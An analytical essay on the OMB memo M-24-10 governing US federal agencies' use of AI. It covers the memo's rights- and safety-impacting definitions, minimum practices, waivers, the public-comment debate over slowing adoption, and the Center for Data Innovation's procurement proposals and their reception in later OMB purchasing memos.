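# ITIF, the Center for Data Innovation and the federal AI memo M-24-10

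## What M-24-10 required of federal agencies

M-24-10 is a memorandum on how US federal agencies govern and use artificial intelligence. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that gives agencies binding management instructions, issued it on 28 March 2024 and replaced it in April 2025. The memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by OMB director Shalanda Young (2024), listed purposes for which AI would count as affecting people's rights or safety unless an agency determined otherwise. It set minimum practices for such AI and required agencies to stop using any that did not meet them. Some commenters on the 2023 draft complained that the definitions could cover innocuous uses, according to OMB's published reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

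The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) and its Center for Data Innovation (the Center) are think tanks involved in the debate over how fast government should adopt AI. Robert Atkinson founded ITIF, a Washington nonprofit, in 2006. By its own account, ITIF promotes policies that accelerate innovation and opposes those that inhibit it, and it wants government itself to adopt new technology. The Center works on data and AI policy. Its *About the Center* page names Daniel Castro as its head, and ITIF lists Castro as its own president. Corporations, foundations and individuals fund both organisations. ITIF's *Our Supporters* page names donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, without individual amounts. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Several of these companies sell AI or the computing behind it, so they have a commercial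 interest in how readily agencies buy. ITIF says it is editorially independent. The similarly named Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) are separate organisations.

### The legal basis

OMB relied on two statutes and an executive order. The U.S. Congress's *AI in Government Act of 2020* gave OMB 270 days to issue a memo on agencies' use of AI, with a draft for public comment first and updates every two years for a decade. The 270 days ran out in September 2021. There was still no memo when Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act in 2022, which essentially repeated the instruction, as Friedler and Selbst (2025) recount in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*. (Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, worked in the Biden White House and contributed to M-24-10, so this is partly an insider's history.)

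Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was more specific. Section 10.1(b) gave OMB 150 days to set required minimum practices and to name federal uses "presumed by default to impact rights or safety" (Federal Register, 2023). The president therefore required the presumption, and OMB could choose which uses to list. OMB had evidently started early, since it released a 26-page draft two days after the signing. It issued the final memo on the 150th day.

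One commenter doubted that OMB had the power to make an agency switch off a system. The doubt had some basis, because the 2020 act is written in advisory terms, such as informing policy, recommending ways to remove barriers and identifying best practices. In reply, OMB cited both that act and the 2022 act, which lets OMB's director address any other concern relevant to appropriate use. It also cited its older authority to set binding policy on information technology.

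### Which agencies and which AI

The memo covered nearly the whole executive branch, including independent regulatory agencies that the executive order had left out. It applied to new and existing AI, whether an agency built or bought it. It defined AI broadly. Young excluded software that only follows rules written by people, but she wrote that no system was too simple to count. Friedler and Selbst point out that this definition includes simple statistical models such as logistic regression, which the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to score the health risks of veterans in its care.

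Basic and applied research fell outside the memo unless its purpose was to develop a particular application for the agency. So did an agency's examination of someone else's AI as the target of an enforcement action. Security and defence bodies had three different arrangements:

- AI that forms part of a national security system, a category that federal law defines, was outside the memo altogether. The executive order had reserved it for a separate National Security Memorandum.
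- Elements of the intelligence community did not have to follow the minimum practices, though OMB encouraged them to.
- The Department of Defense did have to follow them for its other AI. It was exempt only from listing its uses one by one in a public inventory, and had to publish aggregate figures instead.

Commenters worried that an agency could exempt a policing or immigration tool from the memo by citing a trivial national security purpose. OMB answered that statute limits what can be called a national security system, and that such systems are subject to strict controls of their own.

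Each agency head had to designate a Chief AI Officer within 60 days. An existing official with significant AI expertise, such as the chief information officer, could take the post. The officer had to promote AI in the agency, find and remove barriers to its use, and manage its risks. In larger agencies, the officer also served as vice-chair of an AI governance board under the deputy secretary. Those agencies had a year to publish a strategy for removing barriers to responsible AI use.

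### The two definitions

An agency began by reviewing every current and planned use of AI against two definitions. Young defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific individual or entity, where the decision has a "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on that party's:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, which include free speech, voting and protection from discrimination and unlawful surveillance;
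- equal opportunities, such as fair access to schooling, housing, insurance, credit and jobs; or
- access to critical government resources and services, or ability to apply for them, from healthcare to public housing.

M-24-10 defined safety-impacting AI as AI whose output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect safety. The definition covered the safety of human life or well-being, including mental health; the climate or environment; critical infrastructure, including voting systems; and strategic assets, including valuable property and information the government had marked as sensitive or classified.

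The safety definition is looser than the rights definition. It requires only the potential for harm, and it covers a machine that acts without an intervening decision, such as a controller that opens a valve in a water plant. The rights definition requires an actual effect on an identifiable person or entity.

The three rights headings come almost word for word from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House white paper that Friedler helped write. Friedler and Selbst contrast this approach with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) risk framework, which lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. OMB specified which effects agencies had to manage.

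### The presumed purposes

An appendix listed fourteen purposes under each heading. The presumption applied when an agency used AI, or expected to use it, in real-world conditions to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. On the safety list were:

- running the safety-critical functions of dams, electrical grids, traffic control or nuclear reactors;
- maintaining the integrity of elections and voting infrastructure;
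- moving vehicles with full or partial autonomy;
- detecting dangerous weapons or violent acts;
- choosing to summon first responders to an emergency.

The rights list included:

- assessing the risk that individuals pose, identifying suspects or forecasting crime, in law enforcement;
- risk assessments for immigration, asylum or detention;
- screening tenants, valuing homes or underwriting mortgages;
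- hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal;
- deciding who is eligible for critical government services, or detecting fraud in them.

Medical uses such as diagnosis and choice of treatment appeared on both lists in identical words, and so attracted both sets of practices.

Even for a listed use, the Chief AI Officer could determine that a particular application did not meet either definition, and the minimum practices then did not apply to it. The presumption applied to AI that significantly influenced an outcome, but AI can do that without being a principal basis for the decision, as the definitions required. For example, software that sorts job applications influences hiring, so the presumption covered it. But if officials decide mainly on interviews, its output may not be a principal basis for whom they hire.

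Young required the officer to base this determination on a documented risk assessment specific to the system and its context, and did not allow the officer to delegate the decision. The officer had to report the determination to OMB within 30 days with the supporting evidence, and revisit it if conditions changed significantly. Once a year, the agency had to certify that the determination still held and, where law allowed, publish a summary with the reasons. One determination could cover a group of closely related systems if their risks were substantially identical.

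A use that was not on the lists was still subject to the practices if it met a definition. OMB explained that it could not write a complete list because the risk depends on context. OMB's reply elsewhere gives the example of programs that summarise text. Testing one that condenses news articles is very different from testing one that reviews applications for veterans' benefits.

### The minimum practices

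Nine practices applied to both categories, and an agency had to complete three of them before using the AI. First, it had to complete an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose and expected benefit, its risks and the people most exposed to them, and the origin, quality and gaps of the data. The agency had to quantify the benefit where it could, with measures such as lower costs or shorter waits. If a vendor would not supply its data, the agency had to obtain an adequate description of it. Second, the agency had to test the AI in conditions as close as possible to real use. If it had no access to the code, it could query the service and study the outputs. Third, an office with no direct part in developing the system had to review the results. This independent review did not require an outside auditor, because the office could be in the same agency.

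The other six continued for as long as the agency used the AI:

- monitor it for declining performance and for changes in its effect on rights and safety;
- have people review its risks at least once a year and after any significant modification, with a fresh real-world test;
- mitigate new risks, and stop using the AI as soon as practicable if they remain unacceptable;
- train operators, including against automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's suggestion;
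- identify decisions in which the AI may not act without additional human oversight, and provide a fail-safe where nobody could step in fast enough;
- describe the AI in plain language in the agency's public inventory, and give reasonable notice to people who deal with a service that relies on it.

Young added six more requirements for rights-impacting AI. Before using it, the agency had to check whether the model performed worse for some demographic groups and whether it could be using other attributes as proxies for race, age or another protected characteristic. The agency had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. It also had to consult affected communities and, where appropriate, seek public comment, such as through hearings, usability tests or a notice in the Federal Register. OMB explained that hostile comments did not require the agency to drop the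 system unless the agency itself concluded that the use would do more harm than good.

Once the system was running, the agency had to include discrimination in its monitoring. It had to tell people when AI had led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, and explain how to contact the agency and, where applicable, appeal. It had to offer timely human consideration and a possible remedy to anyone who contested the result. It also had to let people opt out in favour of a human alternative, unless the AI was used solely for dealing with fraud, cybersecurity incidents or criminal investigations.

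Some of these duties were firmer than others. Friedler and Selbst distinguish strict requirements, such as testing before deployment, from practices agencies were to apply "where appropriate", such as public feedback. Agencies had to provide human review and opt-out only where practicable and consistent with law.

### Extensions, waivers and stopping

Agencies had until 1 December 2024, about eight months after the memo, to meet these requirements. From that date, an agency had to stop using any rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI that did not comply, unless it had an extension or a waiver. Agencies needed neither to try out a product solely to decide whether to buy it, or to run AI in controlled conditions to carry out the required tests.

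An agency could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year for a particular use of AI that could not feasibly comply in time. It had to apply before 15 October 2024, justify the delay, describe its interim safeguards and present a plan for full compliance. OMB would not renew an extension.

An agency's own Chief AI Officer could waive one or more practices for a specific application, leaving the rest in force. The officer had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days but did not need OMB's approval. Granting a waiver required a written finding, after a risk assessment of that system, that compliance would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or that it would be an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical work. The memo set no expiry date for waivers, but agencies had to certify them each year and publish a summary, as they did for determinations. The officer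 could waive the opt-out on separate, easier grounds, by showing that the human alternative would be less fair or that offering it would impose undue hardship on the agency.

Young told agencies not to use AI, even if they had completed the paperwork for it, when its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks or when tests did not show that it would deliver those benefits. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI in its decisions, as far as the law allowed. Enforcement stayed inside the executive branch. OMB declined to commit in advance to tying agencies' budgets to compliance, and the memo created no rights for the public, so someone denied a benefit could not use the memo to challenge the denial.

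## The objection that the draft would slow adoption, and OMB's reply

OMB's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) set a deadline of 5 December 2023 for public comments on the draft memo, almost five weeks after the draft's release. OMB received 208 submissions. Searches by docket number, title and organisation found none from ITIF or the Center, but they could have missed a filing that neither body posted on its own website. The Center wrote to OMB in April 2024, after the memo was final, in ITIF's *Comments to OMB on Responsible AI Procurement* (2024).

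Trade associations, government contractors and a group of academics and former officials objected that the draft would slow federal use of AI. They argued that its definitions covered low-risk uses, which would then have to follow the full set of minimum practices, and that cautious officials would avoid AI rather than go through them. In Nextgov/FCW's *Experts warn that OMB’s AI guidance could slow federal adoption*, an OMB spokesperson responded that the draft reserved extra safeguards for uses that pose "a meaningful risk to the rights and safety of the public".

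### How much the draft covered

The draft's criteria were easier to meet than the final memo's. In the draft, Young counted AI as rights-impacting if its output "serves as a basis" for a decision with a significant effect on an individual or community, while the final memo required the output to be a principal basis. The draft listed eleven purposes presumed to affect rights and eleven presumed to affect safety, and the presumption applied if the AI would "control or meaningfully influence" the outcome. One listed purpose was deciding who could get "government benefits or services", a phrase Young did not define.

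ITI, which represents technology companies, told OMB that it was "defining virtually all applications as high-risk" and that this would make it difficult or impossible for agencies to adopt AI tools. SIIA, a trade body with nearly 400 members, used almost the same sentence in its *Submission of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2023). The two associations may have shared a draft, so the second filing adds little independent support.

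The sentence overstates the problem. The practices did not apply to research or product trials, and many everyday uses matched neither definition. For example, Friedler and Selbst mention a federal system that detects invasive bullfrogs, which resembles nothing on the draft's lists. SIIA based the claim on a reading of the text rather than a count of federal systems.

SIIA's narrower complaints are more persuasive. The law enforcement entry also covered "surveillance-related risk assessments", which SIIA thought could extend to food and drug inspections. The benefits entry covered decisions to grant access as well as to refuse it, and SIIA wanted it limited to refusals. SIIA also noticed that the definition and the list used different tests, so agencies could not tell whether the list was meant to widen or narrow the definition.

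SIIA's proposed remedy went further than these complaints required. It would have limited safety-impacting AI to systems that could cause death or serious physical injury, leaving out AI that damages voting infrastructure or the environment without physically hurting anyone.

The fullest version of the argument is a letter from Stanford RegLab (2023), a university group that works with agencies on data science. Its six signatories, writing in a personal capacity, included the lab's director, Daniel Ho, and Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer. They welcomed much of the draft, including Chief AI Officers and real-world testing. But they pointed out that "benefits or services" could include a campsite permit from the National Park Service, the price a postal clerk charges for a package, or a research grant of a few thousand dollars.

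The signatories also thought the draft paid too little attention to what the AI was doing inside a programme. At the Social Security Administration, AI might digitise documents, search a file, put cases in order or check draft decisions for errors, while officials made every final decision. They saw little sense in treating these uses as equally rights-impacting.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI OMB Guidance Comments C TEC* (2023), Michael Richards also warned that the rights definition could cover uses that are not high-risk and so hold back efforts at modernising government IT. The Software Alliance, another trade group, found the threshold for triggering the practices unclear.

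### The burden on each use

SIIA and the Stanford signatories accepted safeguards for high-risk systems but objected to applying the same safeguards to everything the definitions covered. SIIA singled out real-world testing and independent evaluation as expensive, and thought self-assessment would be enough for most systems. It probably exaggerated the cost of evaluation, since the draft, like the final memo, let an agency use its own reviewers.

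The Stanford letter focuses more on the extra practices for rights-impacting AI. The signatories thought consultation with affected groups made sense for a chatbot that the public uses, but not for software that digitises documents. They added that the Internal Revenue Service could not usefully consult tax cheats about its enforcement tools. They feared that agencies would take consultation to mean formal rulemaking, even though Young had not asked for that and her draft offered user testing, customer surveys and public meetings as alternatives. Rulemaking took about four years on average in 16 cases that the Government Accountability Office examined.

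The signatories' objection to the rule on discrimination was different, and it covered high-risk systems too. Young told agencies not to use an AI tool if they could not adequately reduce harmful disparities in its performance between demographic groups. But the process the tool would replace may have larger disparities. Suppose officials wrongly reject 12% of one group's applications and 4% of another's, and a model would bring those figures to 6% and 4%. The draft could have barred the model and left the larger gap in place. The signatories asked OMB to allow tools that narrow an existing gap. OMB did not take up that request in its published reply.

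In remarks prepared for a House hearing on 6 December 2023, Ho used the Postal Service as an example of an unworkable opt-out. The service uses AI to read handwritten zip codes. If everyone could choose a human reader instead, he said, it would have to hire thousands of people just to read digits.

The example does not fit the draft very well. Young required an opt-out only "where practicable", and hiring thousands of people to read envelopes is plainly not practicable. Reading a zip code is also unlikely to be the basis for any decision that significantly affects someone's rights. The Stanford letter itself calls the case extreme. Still, the draft did not exempt text recognition as such, so an agency would have had to decide for itself whether the requirements applied.

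### Whether officials would use the exemptions

The draft, like the final memo, did let a Chief AI Officer lift the presumption for a listed use or waive a practice.

The Stanford signatories expected officers to be reluctant to grant exemptions, because an officer who grants one may face scrutiny or sanctions if something goes wrong, while one who leaves the presumption in place has little to fear. As evidence, they cited Pahlka's account of modern GPS satellites that run outdated software because people mistook an off-hand example in policy guidance for a requirement. Ross Nodurft, who heads the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a contractors' group, told the same House hearing that he feared a "risk-averse view on AI".

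Avoiding AI also has drawbacks. Stanford RegLab reported that states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic and fewer than 60% when applications surged. The Internal Revenue Service still had people typing in figures from paper tax returns, although software has been able to read digits for decades. The signatories blamed this manual entry for a backlog of 10.2 million returns.

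This makes the prediction plausible, but no agency had yet applied the rules, and the GPS story is a single anecdote from another field. CDT expected the opposite mistake and warned OMB that "people fail to recognize high-risk AI use cases." It proposed a working group to help agencies classify them.

Data & Society (2023), a research institute, saw the presumption as a way to save time, because OMB had in effect already assessed the risks of systems with known harms and agencies would not have to repeat the work. This is true for an agency with a plainly high-risk system, such as one that forecasts crime, but an agency with a harmless tool in a listed field has to write a risk assessment to escape the presumption. How much the presumption slows agencies down therefore depends on how many harmless tools the lists cover, and none of these commenters estimated that number.

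### One summariser in two offices

OMB's example of a program that summarises text provides a test of the objection. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs buys such a program and gives it to two offices.

The press office uses it to condense news articles for senior staff. This is not a listed purpose, and nobody's rights or safety depend on the summaries. Once the department has checked the use against the definitions, it can go ahead without following the minimum practices. The objection that the draft would slow adoption therefore fails for this use, under both the draft and the final memo.

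The benefits office uses the program on veterans' applications. Eligibility for benefits was a listed purpose, so the presumption applies if the summaries meaningfully influence decisions, which they certainly do if examiners decide from the summary alone. If a summary omits a medical report, a veteran could lose a disability payment, and the examiner would have no reason to notice the omission. The practices are a burden, but they address a real risk. The department would have to test the program on realistic applications, check whether it performs worse for some groups, and give rejected veterans a human review.

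The objection is stronger if examiners read every application in full and use the summary only to navigate the file. Under the draft, the summary might still have counted as "a basis" for the decision, and it could have influenced an examiner who read it first. A cautious department would have applied all the practices or asked its Chief AI Officer to lift the presumption. The final wording makes the presumption easier to lift, because the officer can find that the summary is not a principal basis for the decision.

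The Stanford signatories included summarisation among the lower-level uses that should not trigger the full process, because a human still makes the final decision. That is too generous to summarisation tools, since an official who sees only the summary can consider only what the program left in. OMB was right to make whether the full process applies depend on how the office uses the tool.

### What OMB changed and what it refused

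OMB published its reply to the comments with the final memo. Several of the changes bear directly on the objection:

| Provision | November 2023 draft | Final memo |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting AI | Output is "a basis" for a decision | Output is a principal basis |
| Presumption | AI controls or "meaningfully" influences the outcome | AI controls or "significantly" influences it |
| Benefits decisions on the rights list | Any government benefits or services | Critical government services |
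| Opt-out | Where practicable | Also not required for AI used solely for fraud, cybersecurity incidents or criminal investigations |
| Human review of contested decisions | No mention of existing appeals | Agencies may use and expand existing appeals |
| Deadline for the practices | 1 August 2024 | 1 December 2024 |

The two new thresholds are close to those the Stanford signatories proposed, "the principal basis" and "substantially influence". The signatories had also asked OMB to limit the benefits entry to significant benefits. Now that the text includes the word "critical", it is hard to argue that the entry covers a campsite permit. OMB tightened both tests but left them different from each other, so the mismatch SIIA had complained about remained in the final memo.

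SIIA had asked for relief from the opt-out in fraud and law enforcement work, and OMB largely granted it. The change on appeals also addressed a concern in the Stanford letter that agencies would build a separate appeals system for AI alongside their existing one. OMB moved the deadline because many commenters thought August was too early, especially as OMB's own rules on buying AI were not due until later in the year.

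OMB removed some purposes from the lists and added others, raising the total from 22 to 28. Before adding a purpose, it considered whether a federal agency was likely to use AI for it, whether the use was specific enough for agencies to reduce its risks, and whether the lists already covered it. OMB also moved the lists to an appendix, where it could update them more easily.

Some commenters wanted an exhaustive list, which would have let agencies be certain that everything else was exempt. OMB refused because risk depends on context. It also refused to sort AI into high, limited and low risk as the European Union's AI Act does, and called its own method "more streamlined".

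OMB's argument about context is a good reason not to rely on a fixed list, but it also supports SIIA's request to vary the practices with the level of risk. OMB conceded less on that request. Once a use counted as rights-impacting, an agency started with the same set of practices whether the risk was slight or severe. It could drop a practice only through a waiver or a qualification in the memo's text, such as "where practicable".

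Many commenters also wanted vendors to be able to prove compliance once, on a form that every agency would accept. OMB agreed to share templates and test information through a council of Chief AI Officers, but it would not add the practices to FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud services. FedRAMP assesses a product's security controls, whereas the risks OMB had in mind depend on what an agency does with the product, so a single approval would not work.

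### The groups that wanted stricter rules

OMB also faced pressure to make the memo stricter. The Center for American Progress (2023), a left-leaning think tank, praised the definitions and presumed purposes that the trade associations found too broad. The privacy group EPIC, in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023), argued that OMB should strengthen them. Some commenters wanted outright bans on predictive policing and emotion recognition. OMB declined, saying that agencies already had to give up any use whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. But it did add the biometric identification of suspects, missing persons and victims to the presumed purposes.

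These groups were particularly concerned about exemptions. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked OMB to remove the blanket exemptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems. CDT (2023) wanted each agency's public inventory to show how the agency had classified each use of AI and whether it had granted a waiver. Other commenters proposed putting time limits on waivers or eliminating them.

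OMB kept waivers but made them more visible. In the draft, a waiver lasted as long as the agency used the AI, and the officer had to reconsider it only if conditions changed significantly. The final memo added the yearly certification and the public summary.

This did not satisfy the critics. On the day OMB issued the final memo, the Brennan Center (2024) welcomed "needed safeguards" but said loopholes put civil liberties at risk, and objected to agencies' "expansive discretion" to waive the practices or opt out of them. The ACLU called the range of presumed uses "appropriately broad" but thought exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement significantly weakened it. CDT's Ridhi Shetty told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that it was unclear what checks would apply to waivers.

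Industry seems to have been more satisfied. The programme Federal Drive reported that technology trade associations "generally back" the White House's latest directives on AI. The report introduced an undated interview with ITI's Gordon Bitko, apparently about the final memo.

The dispute over waivers was largely about how Chief AI Officers would use them. The Stanford signatories thought the officers would be too nervous to grant waivers, while the civil liberties groups thought they would grant too many. OMB required agencies to publish their waivers, which gave outsiders some way to check what the officers were doing.

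## What the Center told the government in 2024 and 2025

A month after M-24-10 became final, the Center wrote to OMB about how agencies buy AI. OMB had published ten questions on the subject alongside the memo, in the Federal Register's *Request for Information* (2024). Hodan Omaar, a senior policy manager at the Center, answered three of them on 29 April 2024, the day of the deadline.

Purchasing matters because OMB's memos bind agencies but not the companies that supply them, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out. An agency that has to assess a product's training data depends on the vendor to describe that data, which the vendor may not have to do unless the contract requires it.

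### The April 2024 filing

In its letter, the Center for Data Innovation (2024) took the minimum practices as given and did not dispute the definitions or the presumed purposes. Omaar listed most of the practices that applied to both categories of AI, from impact assessments to public notice, and discussed how contracts could help agencies carry them out. On privacy and civil rights, she wrote that many of the requirements, including real-world testing and monitoring, would help agencies "detect and respond to potential threats". SIIA, by contrast, had complained to OMB about the expense of real-world testing.

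This is only a partial endorsement. OMB had asked how to carry out the memo, not whether its scope was right, and Omaar skipped a question about contract terms for notice and appeals. She gave no view on the extra practices for rights-impacting AI, such as the opt-out.

Omaar's main request was for OMB to support voluntary standard terms for AI contracts. Vendors and agencies often develop a system together, so agencies need technical information that the vendor holds. But licensing agreements lack widely accepted definitions of their basic terms, she wrote, citing a 2022 report from the Global Partnership on AI. That report recommended common definitions of original input data, processed data, untrained models and trained models.

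The lack of definitions could cause trouble. Suppose a vendor cleans up an agency's records and trains a model on them, under a contract that says the agency owns "its data". The agency may think this includes the cleaned records and perhaps the model, while the vendor thinks it means only the original files. Without a standard definition, lawyers have to settle the point again in every contract.

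Omaar also wanted ready-made clauses for agencies' contracts. The EU was already working on some. Jeroen Naves, a legal expert, had worked with two European Commission departments on clauses to match the EU's AI Act, starting from a set the City of Amsterdam developed in 2018. Omaar recommended an American version that built on the same work and matched M-24-10. She wanted OMB to invite outside experts to review the drafts, as the EU was doing.

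She objected to one of the EU's clauses, in which the supplier guarantees that its datasets are "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". She said the AI Act requires this of high-risk systems, but no comparable American law does. She added that error-free or complete data is in many cases not "feasible, practical, or necessary".

She is right about feasibility, since any large file of old benefits claims will contain typing mistakes and missing pages. A model trained on it may still be useful if the agency knows about the problems, and M-24-10 did not require perfect data.

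Omaar proposed a menu of provisions rather than a single contract because agencies buy AI for so many purposes. Common definitions save time only if most contracts use them, and she did not discuss the drawback that each agency could keep writing its own under a voluntary scheme.

She thought vendors were best placed to measure accuracy, reliability and efficiency, and to explain a system's design, its limitations and the origin of its data. She thought agencies should carry out the impact assessment and judge how well the system works in real conditions. For a program that summarises veterans' applications, the vendor would measure how often it leaves out important facts, and the Department of Veterans Affairs would use its own files to find out whether those omissions could make someone lose a payment.

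Omaar's remaining proposals were meant to bring in new vendors. She cited a 2021 report from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, which found that about 87% of federal contracts for robotic process automation went to companies in Virginia and New York. In her view, companies near federal agencies tend to win because they understand a "notoriously complex process", not necessarily because they have the best systems. She suggested that GSA build a single website where firms could find and apply for federal AI contracts, and publish newer figures on who wins them.

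The 87% figure is weak evidence about AI because OMB's definition of AI excludes robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed steps, such as copying numbers from one form to another. The figure also cannot show why those companies won. Omaar's request for newer data was therefore sensible.

### Other statements in 2024

Omaar made much the same case in *OMB Should Help Create Standard Contractual Terms to Streamline the U.S. Government*, a commentary published on the Center's website on 18 June 2024. She wrote that agencies had spent almost $3.3 billion on AI contracts in 2022, but that buying technology from the private sector was slow and favoured established vendors. She did not name M-24-10, but she listed impact assessments, testing in context and independent evaluation among the requirements agencies had to meet. She argued that standard clauses would help agencies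 write contracts that met these requirements, and did not suggest relaxing any of them.

ITIF's *Streamline AI Procurement* (2024) condensed the commentary into a one-paragraph recommendation. A search found no 2024 statements by the Center or ITIF that addressed the final memo more directly than these two pieces, though others may exist. In both, the obstacle to adoption is the procurement system, not the minimum practices.

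### The March 2025 filing

By the time the Center filed its response on 14 March 2025, President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order and his officials were asking for ideas for an AI Action Plan. OMB had not yet replaced M-24-10. Omaar, who signed this filing too, proposed seven priorities (Omaar 2025). Several, such as export controls and partnerships with African countries, had little to do with how agencies use AI.

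She was more critical of federal policy than before. She wrote that Biden's order had told agencies to integrate AI but was "overwhelmingly focused on risk mitigation", with oversight boards, governance guidelines and guardrails. She thought the government should do more than "just play defense".

In the filing, Omaar criticized the order but did not mention M-24-10, its presumptions or its minimum practices. Readers might reasonably extend her criticism to the presumptions and practices, because the order had required OMB to create both. But she did not ask the administration to shorten the lists of presumed purposes, drop a practice or make waivers easier to get.

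She asked the administration to push harder for adoption by staffing and funding the National AI Initiative Office, which dates from Trump's first term, and giving it a clear mandate to speed up the use of AI in government. Her model was the UK's "Scan, Pilot, Scale" approach, in which officials keep looking for promising uses, test them in public services and expand the ones that work.

That approach could have worked alongside M-24-10, which let agencies try products before buying them. Omaar also urged agencies to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers", but she was writing about adoption in industry and did not say which barriers she meant.

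The filing also discusses Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin who went into a nursing home after breaking his leg and ankle in a fall. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, used an AI model to determine how long to cover his care and allegedly stopped paying too soon. Omaar called it unacceptable to ignore faulty systems like this. But she argued that giving up on AI would keep American healthcare inefficient, with nearly a third of spending going to administration.

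She proposed fixing the faulty systems, partly through publicly funded research. She gave the example of INVASE, which uses two neural networks to examine another model's decisions. One network picks out the patient details that may have influenced a decision, such as age or the severity of an injury. The other checks how well those details account for the model's decision.

Omaar wrote that INVASE ensures fair decisions, which overstates what the technique can do. It might reveal that a model gave more weight to a patient's age than to the injury, but someone would still have to decide whether that was fair. It also does nothing for a patient who has already lost coverage. M-24-10's rule on human review addressed that problem for federal agencies, but Omaar did not say whether she supported the rule.

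She also wanted the AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, to focus on evaluating AI after its release, an argument that might seem to count against the memo. She criticised SB 1047, a California bill that she said would have made developers predict a model's harms before training it. She argued that this was impractical because the risks depend on how people use AI as well as on how developers build it.

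M-24-10 also required an advance assessment, but of a particular use rather than a model in general. So Omaar's reasoning fits OMB's emphasis on context fairly well, even though she was arguing for more attention to what happens after deployment.

She also repeated her request for voluntary standard contract terms, but gave different reasons. In April 2024 their main purpose was to bring contracts into line with M-24-10. In 2025 she left that out and said standard terms would speed up adoption. She had earlier treated the EU's clauses as a model to build on, but now said American agencies should avoid importing them, a worry she had first raised in her June commentary. She gave no example of a federal agency using an EU clause.

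Omaar also described the vendor evidence less precisely. She wrote that federal AI contracts in general went largely to companies in Virginia and New York, citing her own June commentary. The only figure for those two states in that commentary is the 87% for robotic process automation.

### How OMB's purchasing memos compare

OMB issued two memos on buying AI in this period. OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), known as M-24-18, is dated 24 September 2024. On 3 April 2025 the new administration replaced it with M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Both overlap with the Center's proposals, but neither adopts them in full:

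| The Center's proposal | M-24-18 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard contract terms | Agencies share sample clauses, publicly where possible | Agencies share clauses in a repository closed to the public |
| Vendors test performance; agencies test in real conditions | Agencies evaluate with their own data, or vendors supply detailed results | Much the same, with close monitoring of tests by vendors |
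| One website for federal AI contracts | No such website | No such website |

In M-24-18, OMB told the council of Chief AI Officers to consider collecting sample clauses and templates for other agencies to use, according to the archived full text in AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* (2024). The memo did not define input data or processed data, the terms that had concerned Omaar. On data quality, OMB was closer to her position than to the EU clause. Agencies had to consider what to ask vendors about the source, quality and suitability of their training data, but vendors did not have to guarantee that the data was error-free.

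OMB trusted vendors somewhat less than the Center did. It accepted that a vendor is sometimes best equipped to monitor a system, but it still required agencies to supervise the work. When an agency ran its own evaluation, it had to choose the data itself and, where practicable, keep that data from the vendor, since a vendor that has seen the data can tune its product to pass.

M-24-18 also set mandatory requirements, not just voluntary options. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to bring existing contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into compliance. OMB specified much of what those contracts had to cover but left the exact wording to agencies.

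M-25-22 came closer to standardisation. It told agencies to prioritise standard treatment of data ownership and intellectual property where possible, and it gave GSA 200 days to build an online repository of purchasing advice. Agencies' contributions to the repository "may include language for standard contract clauses" and the prices they negotiated for common AI systems. Brookings notes that the earlier memo only encouraged GSA to explore such a repository and set no firm deadline.

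But only executive branch agencies can use the repository, so a start-up that has never sold to the government cannot look up the terms it is likely to face. Omaar most wanted to help companies like this, so M-24-18's instruction to share material publicly where possible suited her purpose better.

The similarities do not show that the Center influenced OMB. OMB was considering a standard clause before Omaar wrote, since the question she answered asked whether "a standard clause" would be the best way to get access to vendors' information. The White House's fact sheet on M-24-18, *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024), does not mention the Center, and neither does M-25-22. The 2025 filing went to a different White House office only 20 days before M-25-22 came out.

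### Contract terms in practice

Federal buyers have since reported the kind of difficulty Omaar described. The Government Accountability Office interviewed officials at five agencies for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), and officials at all five said that defining requirements and contract terms was a challenge. Officials working on a system for assessing veterans' claims said their department's standard AI contract language was outdated and that government-wide language on information security would help. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a planning tool through an existing contract to save time, but then could not require the vendor to keep testing it.

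The repository had not solved this. Officials at four agencies, including GSA itself, said they were not prepared to contribute, because their policies did not require them to record what they had learned from buying AI. GAO looked closely at only 13 purchases and does not treat them as representative of the whole government.

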